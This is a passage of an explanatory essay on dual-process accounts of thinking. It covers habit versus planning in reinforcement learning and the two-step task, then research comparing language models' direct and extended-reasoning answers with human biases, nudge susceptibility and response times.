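The rule predicts an increase of $1.60, against 50 cents by Rand's average and a fall of 6 cents by the replication's.

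The direction of the prediction is as uncertain as its size. The developer could have used the same puzzle results to write the rule "under time pressure, people do the right thing 10 percentage points less often". If contributing is the right thing to do, this rule predicts that only 50% of hurried players will contribute, for a total of $8. Both rules fit the marble problem equally well, because the right answer there is also the profitable one. More data from such problems could not show which rule to use for cooperation.

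Even "cooperation" may be too broad a domain for a single rule. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* reports that, in Rand's 2016 meta-analysis, intuition increased cooperation only when selfishness always brought the highest payoff. A rule drawn from anonymous games might therefore fail for colleagues who expect favours in return.

Capraro (2019), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, proposes a more general principle, based on a meta-analysis of cooperation, altruism, honesty, reciprocity and moral judgment. He concludes that intuition favours self-preservation, leading people to avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when they might be harmed themselves) and dislike having less than others. This kind of principle could help a developer guess the direction of an effect in a new social situation, but someone would still have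 to measure its size. It also has no obvious application to non-social problems, such as working out the price of a ball.

A person's unhurried choices may predict their hurried ones better than any general rule about the effects of hurrying. In Bago and colleagues' first three studies, players' hurried first choice matched their unhurried second choice on more than 80% of trials. That figure probably overstates how well such predictions would work elsewhere, since the second choice came straight after the first and concerned the same problem. Still, an assistant that has often seen a customer choose at leisure could start by assuming that the customer will choose the same way in a hurry, and revise that assumption when it proves wrong.

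## The two-step task, which separates habit from planning

Reinforcement learning is the study of how people, animals and programs learn from rewards which actions to take. It offers a two-system model that separates the systems by what the learner stores and calculates rather than by timing. A model-free learner learns the value of actions from past rewards, without representing what the actions lead to. A model-based learner uses a learned model of the environment to work out what each action leads to, then chooses on that basis.

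A commuter who takes the usual road because it has always worked is doing something like model-free learning. Finding a detour after hearing about a traffic jam is model-based because it requires a mental map. Researchers often treat model-free learning as a mathematical version of habit, which they link to System 1, and model-based learning as a version of planning, which they link to System 2. *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) criticizes two-system theories and focuses mainly on this pair because it is among the best defined.

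### Stored values and calculated values

Like CLARION's bottom level, a model-free learner keeps an estimate, Q, of the reward that each action will eventually bring in each situation. After trying an action, the learner updates the estimate:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward received, and r − Q is the prediction error, the difference between that reward and the expected one. The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much each experience changes the estimate. If Q is 0.5 and α is 0.4, a reward of 1 raises Q to 0.7, and a reward of 0 lowers it to 0.3. When a reward comes only after several actions, the learner can also update the value of an early action using the stored value of the situation it led to, so that with practice, credit for the reward reaches the earlier actions.

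To choose, a model-free learner only has to compare the numbers it has stored for its actions. But those numbers don't record what the reward was or how the action led to it, so when circumstances change, an action's number stays the same until the learner tries that action again.

A model-based learner calculates the value of an action when it has to choose:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

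In this formula, s is the present situation, a is the action, and s′ is a situation that might follow. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that s′ will follow, and "max" picks the best action, a′, available in s′. The learner adds up the results for every possible s′. It calculates each value on the right the same way until the chain reaches a reward, as with the courier's routes across town.

### Letting the more certain system decide

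Psychologists had found signs of both kinds of learning in rats. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food tray. Researchers then make the food less attractive, for example by pairing it with illness, and give the rat access to the lever again, but without any food. A rat that plans should press less, because it can foresee getting food it no longer wants, while a rat that relies on stored values should press as much as before.

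Rats use both habit and planning, depending on their training. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) that the brain runs both kinds of learning and acts on whichever estimate is more certain.

Planning makes good use of scarce experience, because one discovery about the food immediately changes the value of every action that leads to it. But each further step of planning adds error, since a brain with limited capacity has to leave out some possible futures. Looking up a stored value adds no such error, but stored values need many attempts before news about the food reaches the earliest actions. This explains four findings about rats:

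| Training and action | Do rats respond less for unwanted food? | Daw, Niv and Dayan's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate training, pressing one lever | Yes | Stored values are still unreliable |
| Extensive training, pressing one lever | No | Stored values have become reliable, and planning adds error |
| Extensive training, two actions for two foods | Yes | Experience is spread too thinly to make stored values reliable |
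| Extensive training, entering the food tray | Yes | The food is one step away, so planning adds little error |

The evidence for the last row is the weakest, because the difference was statistically significant only when the experimenters pooled several groups of rats.

Daw, Niv and Dayan measured uncertainty as variance, the spread of a system's estimate over possible values. Suppose planning gives an action a value of 0.6 with a variance of 0.02, and the stored value is 0.8 with a variance of 0.01. The brain would use 0.8 because its variance is lower, not because the value is higher. Even a gamble's value can be certain in this sense, as when a learner knows that a lever gives a reward exactly half the time.

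In this account, habit and planning pursue the same goal, and each takes over where it is likely to be more accurate. This differs from the common idea of a rational planner struggling against an impulsive or emotional system. The account does not fully solve the switch problem, because in the simulations both systems calculate their estimates before the comparison. Choosing the more certain estimate therefore improves accuracy but saves no planning. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested an extension that could save some, in which the planner stops partway along a path and uses a stored value for the rest.

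Brain damage provides separate evidence that rats have both systems. When researchers damage the dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, even heavily trained rats stop working for food they no longer want. When researchers instead damage part of the prefrontal cortex, even moderately trained rats keep working for unwanted food. Each system can apparently work without the other, at least in rats.

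### A reward after a rare transition

Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that could separate the two kinds of learning in people (*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). Seventeen healthy adults played 201 rounds in a brain scanner. In each round they chose between two Tibetan characters, which took them to one of two differently coloured screens. There they chose between two more characters and either won money or got nothing.

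Each first choice led to one colour 70% of the time (a common transition) and to the other colour 30% of the time (a rare transition). These probabilities stayed fixed, but the chance of winning with each final character drifted between 25% and 75%, so the players had to keep learning. They knew beforehand that each first choice led mainly to one colour, but they had to discover which.

The two kinds of learner favor different choices after a rare transition. Suppose, for simplicity, that each screen has only one final character, every value starts at 0.5, and α is 0.4. The left choice usually leads to pink and the right choice to blue. A player chooses left, unexpectedly lands on blue, and wins.

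A model-free learner credits the choice that came before the win. If it uses only the final reward, the value of left becomes

0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.70

Right stays at 0.50, so the learner now prefers left.

A model-based learner instead raises the value of blue from 0.5 to 0.7 and works out which choice is more likely to lead there:

left = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56
right = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

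It now prefers right, the option it did not choose. The next table gives the value of left minus the value of right after each kind of round, always starting from 0.5 and a choice of left. A positive number favours choosing left again.

| Previous round | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| Rare transition, win | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| Common transition, no win | −0.20 | −0.08 |
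| Rare transition, no win | −0.20 | +0.08 |

The model-free learner repeats a first choice that led to a win, whether the transition was common or rare. For the model-based learner, a win after a rare transition makes repeating that choice less likely. Counting how often a player repeats the first choice after wins and losses, with common and rare transitions, should therefore show how the player learns.

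### The original finding

The players in Daw, Gershman and colleagues' experiment showed both patterns. On average they were more likely to repeat a choice that had won, but less so if the win had followed a rare transition. To put a number on this, the researchers fitted a model that combines the two values:

Q = w × Q(model-based) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free)

The weight w ranges from 0 for a pure model-free learner to 1 for a pure planner. For each player, the researchers found the values of w and the other settings that made the player's actual choices most probable. The median weight was 0.39, and the middle half of the players fell between 0.29 and 0.59.

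In the worked example, a player with a weight of 0.39 would still favour left after the rare win, but by only 0.09 instead of 0.20. The player would switch to right only with a weight above about 0.71. The threshold is this high because planning favours right less strongly than habit favours left, since neither first choice reliably leads to blue.

The evidence for a mixture of planning and model-free learning was strong for the group but weaker for individual players. The mixture fitted significantly better than pure planning for 14 of the 17 players, but significantly better than pure model-free learning for only 5. With 201 choices per player, a modest amount of planning is hard to detect in one person.

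Daw, Gershman and colleagues also concluded from the brain scans that the two kinds of learning may be more integrated than most theories assumed. Researchers had associated activity in the ventral striatum with model-free prediction errors, but the scans showed that it also reflected model-based predictions, and more so in players whose choices involved more planning. Planning may train habits, so that a person can later repeat the planned choices without planning again. SOFAI works in a similar way when its fast solver uses a record of its slow solver's moves.

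Other researchers have since questioned whether the task provides any evidence of a model-free system. Ding addressed these doubts in a doctoral thesis, using brain scans from a much larger group of participants, and reported both model-free and model-based learning.

### Planners who misunderstand the task

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare came to doubt that people mix the two kinds of learning while studying habits with their own two-step task. Their blog post *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how winning sometimes made participants less likely to repeat a choice, which neither kind of learning could explain. They decided that participants had misunderstood the task, and rewrote the instructions as a story.

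In one version, the player flies a magic carpet to one of two mountains, but strong wind sometimes forces it to land on the other. Another version uses spaceships. Both keep the original probabilities but give a reason for the rare transitions. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, report that people given these instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence.

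An earlier poster by Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), also titled *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, gives preliminary figures for 45 participants, 21 in one version and 24 in the other. It compares these participants with the 17 in Daw, Gershman and colleagues' study and with 206 who played a version with abstract instructions in a 2016 study.

| Version | Median weight on planning | Middle half of players |
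|---|---|---|
| Original, 2011 | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Abstract version, 2016 | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
| Magic carpet | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| Spaceship | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

With either story, the planning pattern in people's repeated choices, in which a rare transition reverses the effect of a win, was 5.9 times as strong as in the 2016 study (95% confidence intervals 4.7 to 7.2 for one story and 4.5 to 7.3 for the other). A near-pure planner can still have an estimated weight below 0.8, because the maximum is 1 and errors in estimating a true planner's weight can only lower it.

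Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated planners with mistaken ideas about the task. Some believed that choosing a particular first character brought bad luck and halved the value of the final characters. Others learned more after a common transition (α = 0.8) than after a rare one (α = 0.2), as a person might if they dismissed rare transitions as flukes. None of these simulated players had a model-free system, but the standard analysis classified them as mixtures of model-based and model-free learning.

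The worked example shows how this happens. The table again gives the value of left minus the value of right.

| Previous round | Accurate planner | Planner who learns little from rare transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | +0.08 | +0.16 |
| Rare transition, win | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Common transition, no win | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| Rare transition, no win | +0.08 | +0.04 |

For the accurate planner, the two numbers after a win average zero, so winning has no overall effect on whether it repeats a choice. For the mistaken planner, they average +0.06 after a win and −0.06 after no win. In the standard analysis, that overall effect of winning counts as habit.

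The spaceship version supports this explanation. Different opening displays could have the same meaning, and a win after one display would not change a simple model-free learner's choice on another. For the participants, a win had about the same influence on either display, as one would expect if they were planning with a mistaken model.

However, the magic carpet story does not always lead people to rely almost entirely on planning. When researchers in Madrid gave the carpet instructions to 59 students, their choices again looked like a mixture of habit and planning, with a clearly lower weight on planning than in the earlier carpet experiment. Excluding students who had answered questions about the task incorrectly made little difference. Misunderstanding the task can make people appear to mix the two when they don't, but it probably does not explain every mixture researchers have found.

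A model-free learner can also be mistaken for a planner. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018), a small change to the rewards was enough to cause this error with a simulated learner. Suppose that the chance of reward stays at 80% for pink and 20% for blue. The learner comes to prefer left, which usually leads to pink, and tends to repeat it. Most rewarded rounds with common transitions, and most unrewarded rounds with rare ones, begin with a choice of left. The learner therefore repeats its choice more often after those rounds, as a planner would. Adding the player's first choice and the final colour to the analysis can correct the error, but only if the researcher knows that the correction is needed.

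### Learning the task with and without instructions

In most of these experiments, people learned how the task worked from instructions. In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) studied what people do when they have to discover it. They simplified the task to four circles on a screen and told participants nothing about how the circles were connected. Each first choice led to its usual side circle 80% of the time.

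The researchers recruited 204 people in Lisbon and New York, of whom 109 were healthy volunteers, 46 had obsessive-compulsive disorder and 49 had mood or anxiety disorders. The main results for healthy people come from 67 volunteers who played a version with fixed transition probabilities. Everyone played four sessions of 300 rounds in one day. Before the last session, the researchers explained the task to all the patients and some of the healthy volunteers.

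In the first session, people tended to repeat choices that had won, and the transition had no significant effect on their choices. By the third session, after 900 rounds of practice, a model that included planning fitted only 10 of the 67 volunteers significantly better than a purely model-free one. The explanation then greatly increased planning in both healthy people and patients.

Participants seem to have learned the transitions before they used them to make choices. Even in the first session, they pressed the second key about 399 milliseconds after a common transition and 514 after a rare one. They must have been preparing for the usual circle, although their first choices gave no clear sign that they knew which circle was usual. A learner can therefore have a model of the environment without using it to plan.

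These results suggest that most people fall back on simple reinforcement when nobody has explained a task. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also tested three models of planners with false beliefs, and all three fitted the uninstructed choices worse than the standard models. That counts against Feher da Silva and Hare's explanation in this setting, although people could hold many other false beliefs.

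The results also matter for how psychiatrists interpret the weight. Earlier studies had found that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder plan less in two-step tasks. In this experiment, fewer of them than healthy people discovered through practice how to plan, but the explanation helped both groups about equally. People with the disorder may therefore have trouble learning how the task works, rather than planning once they know.

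### Adapting to what the environment rewards

People who know how a task works may still plan only when it helps. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 140 psychology students, using a task adapted from *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (Kool and colleagues, 2017). Each round began with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flew to a red planet and the other to a purple one. The number of points available on each planet changed slowly.

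If a student wins many points by flying to the red planet and then sees the other pair of ships, a planner will choose the ship in that pair that goes to red. A model-free learner has no reason to, because the points raised only the value of the ship the student chose. When the same pair keeps returning, both learners can repeat the successful choice.

For the first 125 rounds, half the students saw the same pair as in the previous round 80% of the time, while for the other half the pair changed 80% of the time. All the students then played another 125 rounds in which the pair changed half the time, and the researchers fitted the mixture model to these rounds only. Students who had experienced frequent changes gave more weight to planning, by a modest 0.4 standard deviations.

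Nobody told the students how often the pairs would change, and nobody paid them for earning points. They seem to have learned from experience how useful planning was. Another explanation is that frequent changes gave them practice in connecting the two pairs, which made planning easier. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it measured the change in weight but not how hard the students found planning.

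In Held and colleagues' simulations, giving planning more weight earned more points when pairs changed often (a correlation of 0.17) but not detectably more when they mostly repeated. Even when pairs changed often, the benefit was small, so a person who never planned would have lost few points.

### How the division distorts research questions

Collins and Cockburn object to treating "model-based" and "model-free" as the basic parts of the mind. Planning requires a person to know which outcomes are valuable and where actions lead, search through the possibilities, and keep a goal in mind. If stress lowers someone's weight on planning, it could have impaired any of these abilities, and the lower weight alone doesn't show which.

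The two kinds of learning also share parts. In the standard analysis of the two-step task, the planner learns the value of each final character with the same update as a model-free learner. Both learners must also turn values into choices, and a person who likes to explore will sometimes choose the lower-valued option however they calculated the values.

Other strategies fit neither description. A person might repeat a choice that won and change one that lost, which requires remembering only the last round and would look model-free in the two-step task. Someone else might believe that a win is due after several losses, or switch after every second win. A model with a single weight places all these people somewhere between habit and planning, even if they are doing neither.

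Some algorithms, such as the successor representation, fall between habit and planning. The successor representation stores how often each choice leads to each later situation and combines this record with up-to-date rewards. It can respond immediately when a reward changes, as a planner does, but its record adjusts slowly when choices start leading to different situations. An experiment that changes only the rewards would not distinguish it from a planner.

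The division between model-based and model-free learning only partly matches older two-system theories. Collins and Cockburn point out that neither algorithm includes emotion, that most reinforcement learning does not cover judging by similarity or inventing rules, and that nobody has established that model-based choices are the conscious ones. Researchers have linked model-based learning to goal-directed behaviour in separate tests, but have had more trouble linking model-free learning to habits.

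### Learning without stored values

Anne Collins has since proposed that much of what looks like model-free learning in people may not involve learning values at all. In a 2025 paper on habit and working memory, she reanalysed seven data sets with hundreds of participants. They came from simpler tasks, in which people learn by trial and error how to respond to each of several stimuli.

As Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* summarises the proposal, people combine two processes. Working memory quickly records which responses succeeded, but it holds little and soon forgets. A slower habit process strengthens the link between a stimulus and whatever response the person makes, even if the response was wrong. In the notation used for model-free learning, one could write the strength of the habit, H, as

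H ← H + α(1 − H)

The formula no longer includes the reward, r, so a habit strengthens equally after a success or a failure. With α at 0.4, a habit of strength 0.5 grows to 0.7 in both cases, whereas a model-free value of 0.5 would fall to 0.3 after a failure.

Working memory and habit together can look like a process that learns the values of actions, although neither learns them. Working memory leads the person to choose mostly correct responses, and the habit process strengthens those responses because the person keeps making them. The difference from value learning appears when people have to learn about many stimuli at once and working memory cannot keep up. Collins found that people under this load did not avoid responses that had already failed, whereas a learner that updates values from rewards should avoid them.

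This account still has two processes, but they do not fit the usual pairing of fast with effortless and slow with effortful. Working memory, which Evans and Stanovich use to define slow thinking, supports faster learning here than habit does. That difference is in how quickly people learn a response, which is separate from how quickly they can produce it. Collins's evidence also comes from tasks with no transitions to plan around, so it casts doubt on the model-free half of the mixture more than on planning in the two-step task.

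### What a fitted weight can tell a modeller

None of these criticisms affects model-free and model-based learning as algorithms. The two algorithms store different things, adapt to different changes and require different amounts of calculation. An engineer can use either one or combine them. Kool and colleagues (2018) describe how combining them can provide some of the speed of habit and some of the accuracy of planning.

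Inferring the algorithms from a person's choices is much harder. Suppose three players each have a fitted weight of 0.4. One combines a stored value with a calculated one in every round. Another plans in some rounds and repeats past choices in the rest. The third always plans, but mistakenly ignores what happens after rare transitions. The weight may predict all three players' choices about equally well as long as the task stays the same.

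The players could start to behave differently as soon as someone explained how the transitions work. The third player could start planning accurately at once, while the other two might carry on as before. To predict the players' next choices, a program would need information about what each believed about the task, which the weight does not record.

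## Language models with and without extended reasoning, compared with people

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can answer a question directly or first generate text that works through the problem, which is known as extended reasoning. Many AI researchers liken direct answers to System 1 and extended reasoning to System 2. The survey *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) describes ordinary language models as making fast decisions by rules of thumb, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as emulating slower, more deliberate thought. Lee (2026), in *AI shifts toward 'slow thinking' as agent era approaches*, reports that Ed Chi, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, described the industry's direction in the same terms.

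The analogy between language models and human reasoning can mean that a model makes the same mistakes as people, that it needs more steps on problems that take people longer, or that it reaches its answers by the same process. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, shared mistakes don't establish a shared process, since two pupils can get the same sum wrong for different reasons if one misreads a digit and the other never learned to carry.

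### One network, two ways of answering

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network calculates a probability for every possible next token, the program picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. A model that answers 17 × 24 directly has to produce 408 in only a run or two. If it first generates "10 × 24 = 240" and "7 × 24 = 168", both results become part of its input and it only has to add them. This resembles Sotala's account of slow thinking, in which working memory lets a person chain fast steps together. But a model's text can hold thousands of tokens, while human working memory holds only a few items.

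Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DualSpec*, express the difference with a formula. When a model answers directly, its answer a depends only on the text so far, s. With extended reasoning, the probability of the answer becomes

p(a | s) = Σ p(z | s) × p(a | s, z)

Here z is one possible piece of reasoning, and the sum is over all possible pieces. In practice the model generates a single z and then bases its answer on it. When one model runs in both modes, the same network computes every probability, and the slow mode runs the same computation as the fast mode, but more times.

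Developers also train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which makes useful intermediate text more likely. Some of these models, such as Qwen3, can run with reasoning switched on or off. Other products use separate networks. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, GPT-5 sends each request to either a fast model or a deeper reasoning model. SOFAI's language-model version also paired two models.

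A language model that answers directly may be classed as System 1 in one survey and System 2 in another, depending on what it is compared with. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* classes ordinary language models as System 2 because they generate text one token at a time, and keeps "System 1" for programs that choose an answer without generating any text.

### Human errors in language models

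*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) tested several models on problems from the cognitive reflection test, such as the bat-and-ball problem, and on trick questions like the one about Moses and the Ark. GPT-3 made errors very similar to those people make, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided them.

Another version of this work, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), by Hagendorff, Fabi and Michal Kosinski, examined whether the newer models succeeded because they reasoned in text. The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their steps, but they still solved the great majority of the reflection problems when the researchers prevented them from doing so. As with De Neys's human participants, correct answers did not require slow thinking. The researchers suspect that the models had met enough similar problems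 in training to answer directly.

More recent models also do far better than people on a modified version of Wason's card task. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, published in 2026, gives these shares of correct answers:

| | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude | 98.3% | 94.8% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 84.9% | 87.9% | 45.3% |
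| People | 19.0% | 29.3% | 49.1% |

ChatGPT's score in Russian is close to the human score, but it may have chosen different wrong cards. In most of the table, a researcher who used one of these models to predict people's answers would expect far too few mistakes.

### Nudges on shopping agents

Models that solve such puzzles can still be easy to steer. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that influences people without removing any options. Some theorists divide nudges into automatic ones, such as a preselected option, and reflective ones, such as information about what other customers think.

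*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of nudge on agents that operate a web browser. The researchers sent 3,600 agents to a simulated grocery shop to buy one of two products in each of six categories. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ran the agents, half with reasoning off and half with it set to high. In one version of the shop, one product in each pair was already selected. In another, one product carried a label saying it had the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so an agent that ignored the nudge would choose the promoted product half the time.

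Some of the same researchers then repeated the experiment with decision models. A decision model takes a description of a situation and a list of options, and gives each option a probability without generating any text. The developers of one such model call it a "System One model". In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) ran each of three decision models through the shop 600 times.

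| Share choosing the promoted product | No nudge | Preselected | Satisfaction label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, reasoning off | about 50% | 92% | 96% |
| Language models, high reasoning | about 50% | 86% | 98% |
| Decision models | 47–49% | 97.5–99.9% | 75–96% |

On average, reasoning weakened the effect of preselection and slightly strengthened the effect of the satisfaction label. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirects an agent's susceptibility to nudges without removing it. Models differed widely, however. With high reasoning, the share of trials in which Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product fell from 84% to 48%, so the nudge no longer worked, while the share in which GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label rose from 91% to 99%.

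A simpler explanation, which does not involve two kinds of nudge, is that a satisfaction label contains information about the product and a preselected box does not. The user had asked for six products without stating any preferences, so an agent that considered the evidence would have some reason to follow the label and none to keep the preselected product.

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) partly tests this explanation. In its game, a player pays to uncover prize values hidden in a table and then chooses a basket of prizes. Some players received an early suggestion that the researchers had picked at random. People accepted it 35% of the time and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning 64% of the time, and acceptance fell as reasoning increased. Like a satisfaction label, a suggestion works only if the agent takes it into account, yet here reasoning made agents less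 likely to follow it. Whether a nudge is informative therefore seems to matter more than whether it is reflective. Informativeness does not explain everything, however, because more reasoning also made agents less likely to accept default baskets, which were better than average in this game.

Kaltenpoth and colleagues argue that decision models behave as dual-process theory predicts for System 1, because preselection affected them more than the label did, and they contrast this with language models that used high reasoning. But the language models followed the label more often than the preselection even with reasoning off (96% against 92%), so a lack of reasoning cannot by itself explain why decision models showed the opposite pattern. The way decision models operate the shop might explain it. At each step the model chooses something to click, and a preselected product needs no click, so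 a model that moves on to the next category keeps that product. Kaltenpoth and colleagues also caution that the software and the instructions differed between the two experiments.

The shop agents responded more strongly to both nudges than the people in the original experiment did. In that experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking were only slightly less likely than others to keep a preselected product. Turning on a model's reasoning had a larger and more consistent effect, though this is very different from comparing people with different temperaments.

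Cherep and colleagues' game also shows that similar scores can come from different ways of playing. When one basket was preselected, people earned 175 points on average, and nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179. But people accepted the preselected basket 88% of the time, while several models always accepted it. Most models also uncovered far more or far fewer values than people did.

### Tokens and response times

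Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) tested whether the problems that take people more effort also take reasoning models more effort. They gave both groups seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles about working out how a coloured grid changes. They timed the people and counted the models' tokens, since a model's speed depends on its hardware. As MIT News reported in *The cost of thinking*, the problems that took people longer also required more tokens. Arithmetic required the least time and the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles required the most of both.

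*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between tokens and response times within a type of problem was 0.57. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise exactly in step, and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlation between the averages for the seven types was 0.97. The lower number is more informative because any reasonable way of solving problems would take more steps for a grid puzzle than for a short sum, so a high correlation between the seven averages reveals little about how the problems are solved.

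In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) used problems whose difficulty is hard to judge from their form. Each of the 160 items gave the beginning and end of a short story, and participants chose which of two events better explained what happened in between. One story begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with people having to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance.

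Arthur compared the response times of 120 people with the number of tokens generated by seven reasoning models. Corrected for item length, the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, so token counts accounted for 5% to 30% of the variation in people's times. DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained as a reasoning model but was told to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20. This was not significantly lower than DeepSeek-R1's 0.33, so it is unclear how much of the match comes from reasoning training.

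The models and people also failed on similar items. People were right 82.5% of the time on the items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as evidence that the models reasoned about the stories rather than memorised the answers. But 47.8% is about what guessing between two options would produce, so some of the items that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, which could explain some of the agreement.

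The evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that harder content moderation decisions took people longer and led models to use more tokens. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested 50 items built from invented words. OpenAI's o4-mini used more tokens on the items that took people longer, but the results across models did not support a general match between token use and human response times.

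### What a match in effort can show

De Varda and colleagues' finding drew several published criticisms. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much one open model, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned on six of the original tasks, and in one condition removed the reasoning altogether. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also used about as many tokens to add single-digit numbers as double-digit ones, although people take longer to add double-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models may simply have learned from their training data to write more about harder problems.

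The accuracy result shows that the model did not need its intermediate text for most of these problems. People's accuracy on classic reasoning problems also falls only moderately when researchers hurry them, so the result does not show that the model is unlike people.

Hu and Wang tested the arithmetic more thoroughly. They compared easier and harder sums in 16 ways, such as with and without carrying, and repeated each comparison at three levels of reasoning effort. The harder sums required more tokens in 47 of the 48 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than 48 independent comparisons would be, because the effort setting barely changed the number of tokens used for arithmetic, so the three sets of results nearly duplicate one another. Still, the harder sums required more tokens in all 16 comparisons at two of the settings, which is hard to reconcile with a model that writes the same amount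 for every sum.

Hu and Wang tested whether a higher reasoning-effort setting would make a model's token counts match people's times more closely. The setting made almost no difference to the match, since it had little effect on the token counts. They infer that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that training determines how a model divides its tokens among problems. This may hold only for the two models and the fairly short problems they used, because other models generate much more text at higher settings.

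They also cite evidence that models do not merely copy the lengths of the examples they learn from. When developers trained smaller models to imitate a reasoning model's text, the average correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. Training by imitation should have preserved the correlation if imitation were its source.

Even a strong match would not show that people and models reason by the same process. Hu and Wang summarise Dujmović's criticism, which compares people and models to a bird and a car, which can behave alike in some respects without sharing a mechanism. Another critic doubts that the intermediate text reflects the model's computation. De Varda himself told MIT News that the text often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. In their replies to the critics, he and his colleagues defend a match in how much effort problems take, not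 in the steps people and models use to solve them.

People and models could also behave in opposite ways on a single problem even if their averages match. Suppose that people give up quickly on a puzzle they don't expect to solve, while a model that is making no progress keeps generating text. Both might still spend more effort on hard puzzles than on easy ones, which is all the correlation measures. The correlation would therefore not be enough to predict how long a particular person will keep trying.

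### When the slow style or longer reasoning lowers scores

In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether slow answers are simply better, as the analogy might suggest, by training models towards one style or the other. They assembled 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive answer and an analytical one. For a question about whether a fasting diet works, for example, the intuitive answer points to the celebrities who follow it, while the analytical answer considers evidence and individual health. Both kinds of answer were about 83 tokens long, so that length would not favour either style in training. Even so, the models trained towards System 2 wrote more than those trained towards System 1 when asked to put their test answers into final form.

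These are the scores of Llama-3-8B, a small model, after training with a common method called DPO:

| Test | Trained towards System 1 | Before training | Trained towards System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-equation word problems (SingleEq) | 77.2% | 90.7% | 94.4% |
| Addition and subtraction problems (AddSub) | 80.8% | 82.5% | 89.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 72.8% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
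| Common sense in several steps (StrategyQA) | 68.2% | 67.6% | 60.9% |

Ziabari and colleagues conclude that the analytical style suits arithmetic and the intuitive style suits common sense. The claim about arithmetic is better supported. On the common-sense tests, intuitive training gained at most 1.4 points over the original model, and the large gap on StrategyQA arose because analytical training lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. With a second training method, the drop was only 0.2 points. When the researchers mixed analytical and intuitive answers in different proportions, accuracy changed gradually from one extreme to the other, so the two styles are ends of a scale, at least in these models.

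Understanding other people's beliefs is another area where more reasoning may not help. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on three tests. HiToM has the most deeply nested questions, about what one character thinks another thinks, up to four levels deep. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of beliefs, desires and emotions. Each cell gives the score without extended reasoning and then with it.

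| | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.8%, 48.1% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 67.4%, 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6%, 68.0% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 75.4%, 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, then R1 | 69.4%, 54.9% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 76.3%, 80.1% |
| GPT-4o, then o3 | 60.7%, 74.7% | 82.2%, 81.7% | 79.7%, 81.8% |

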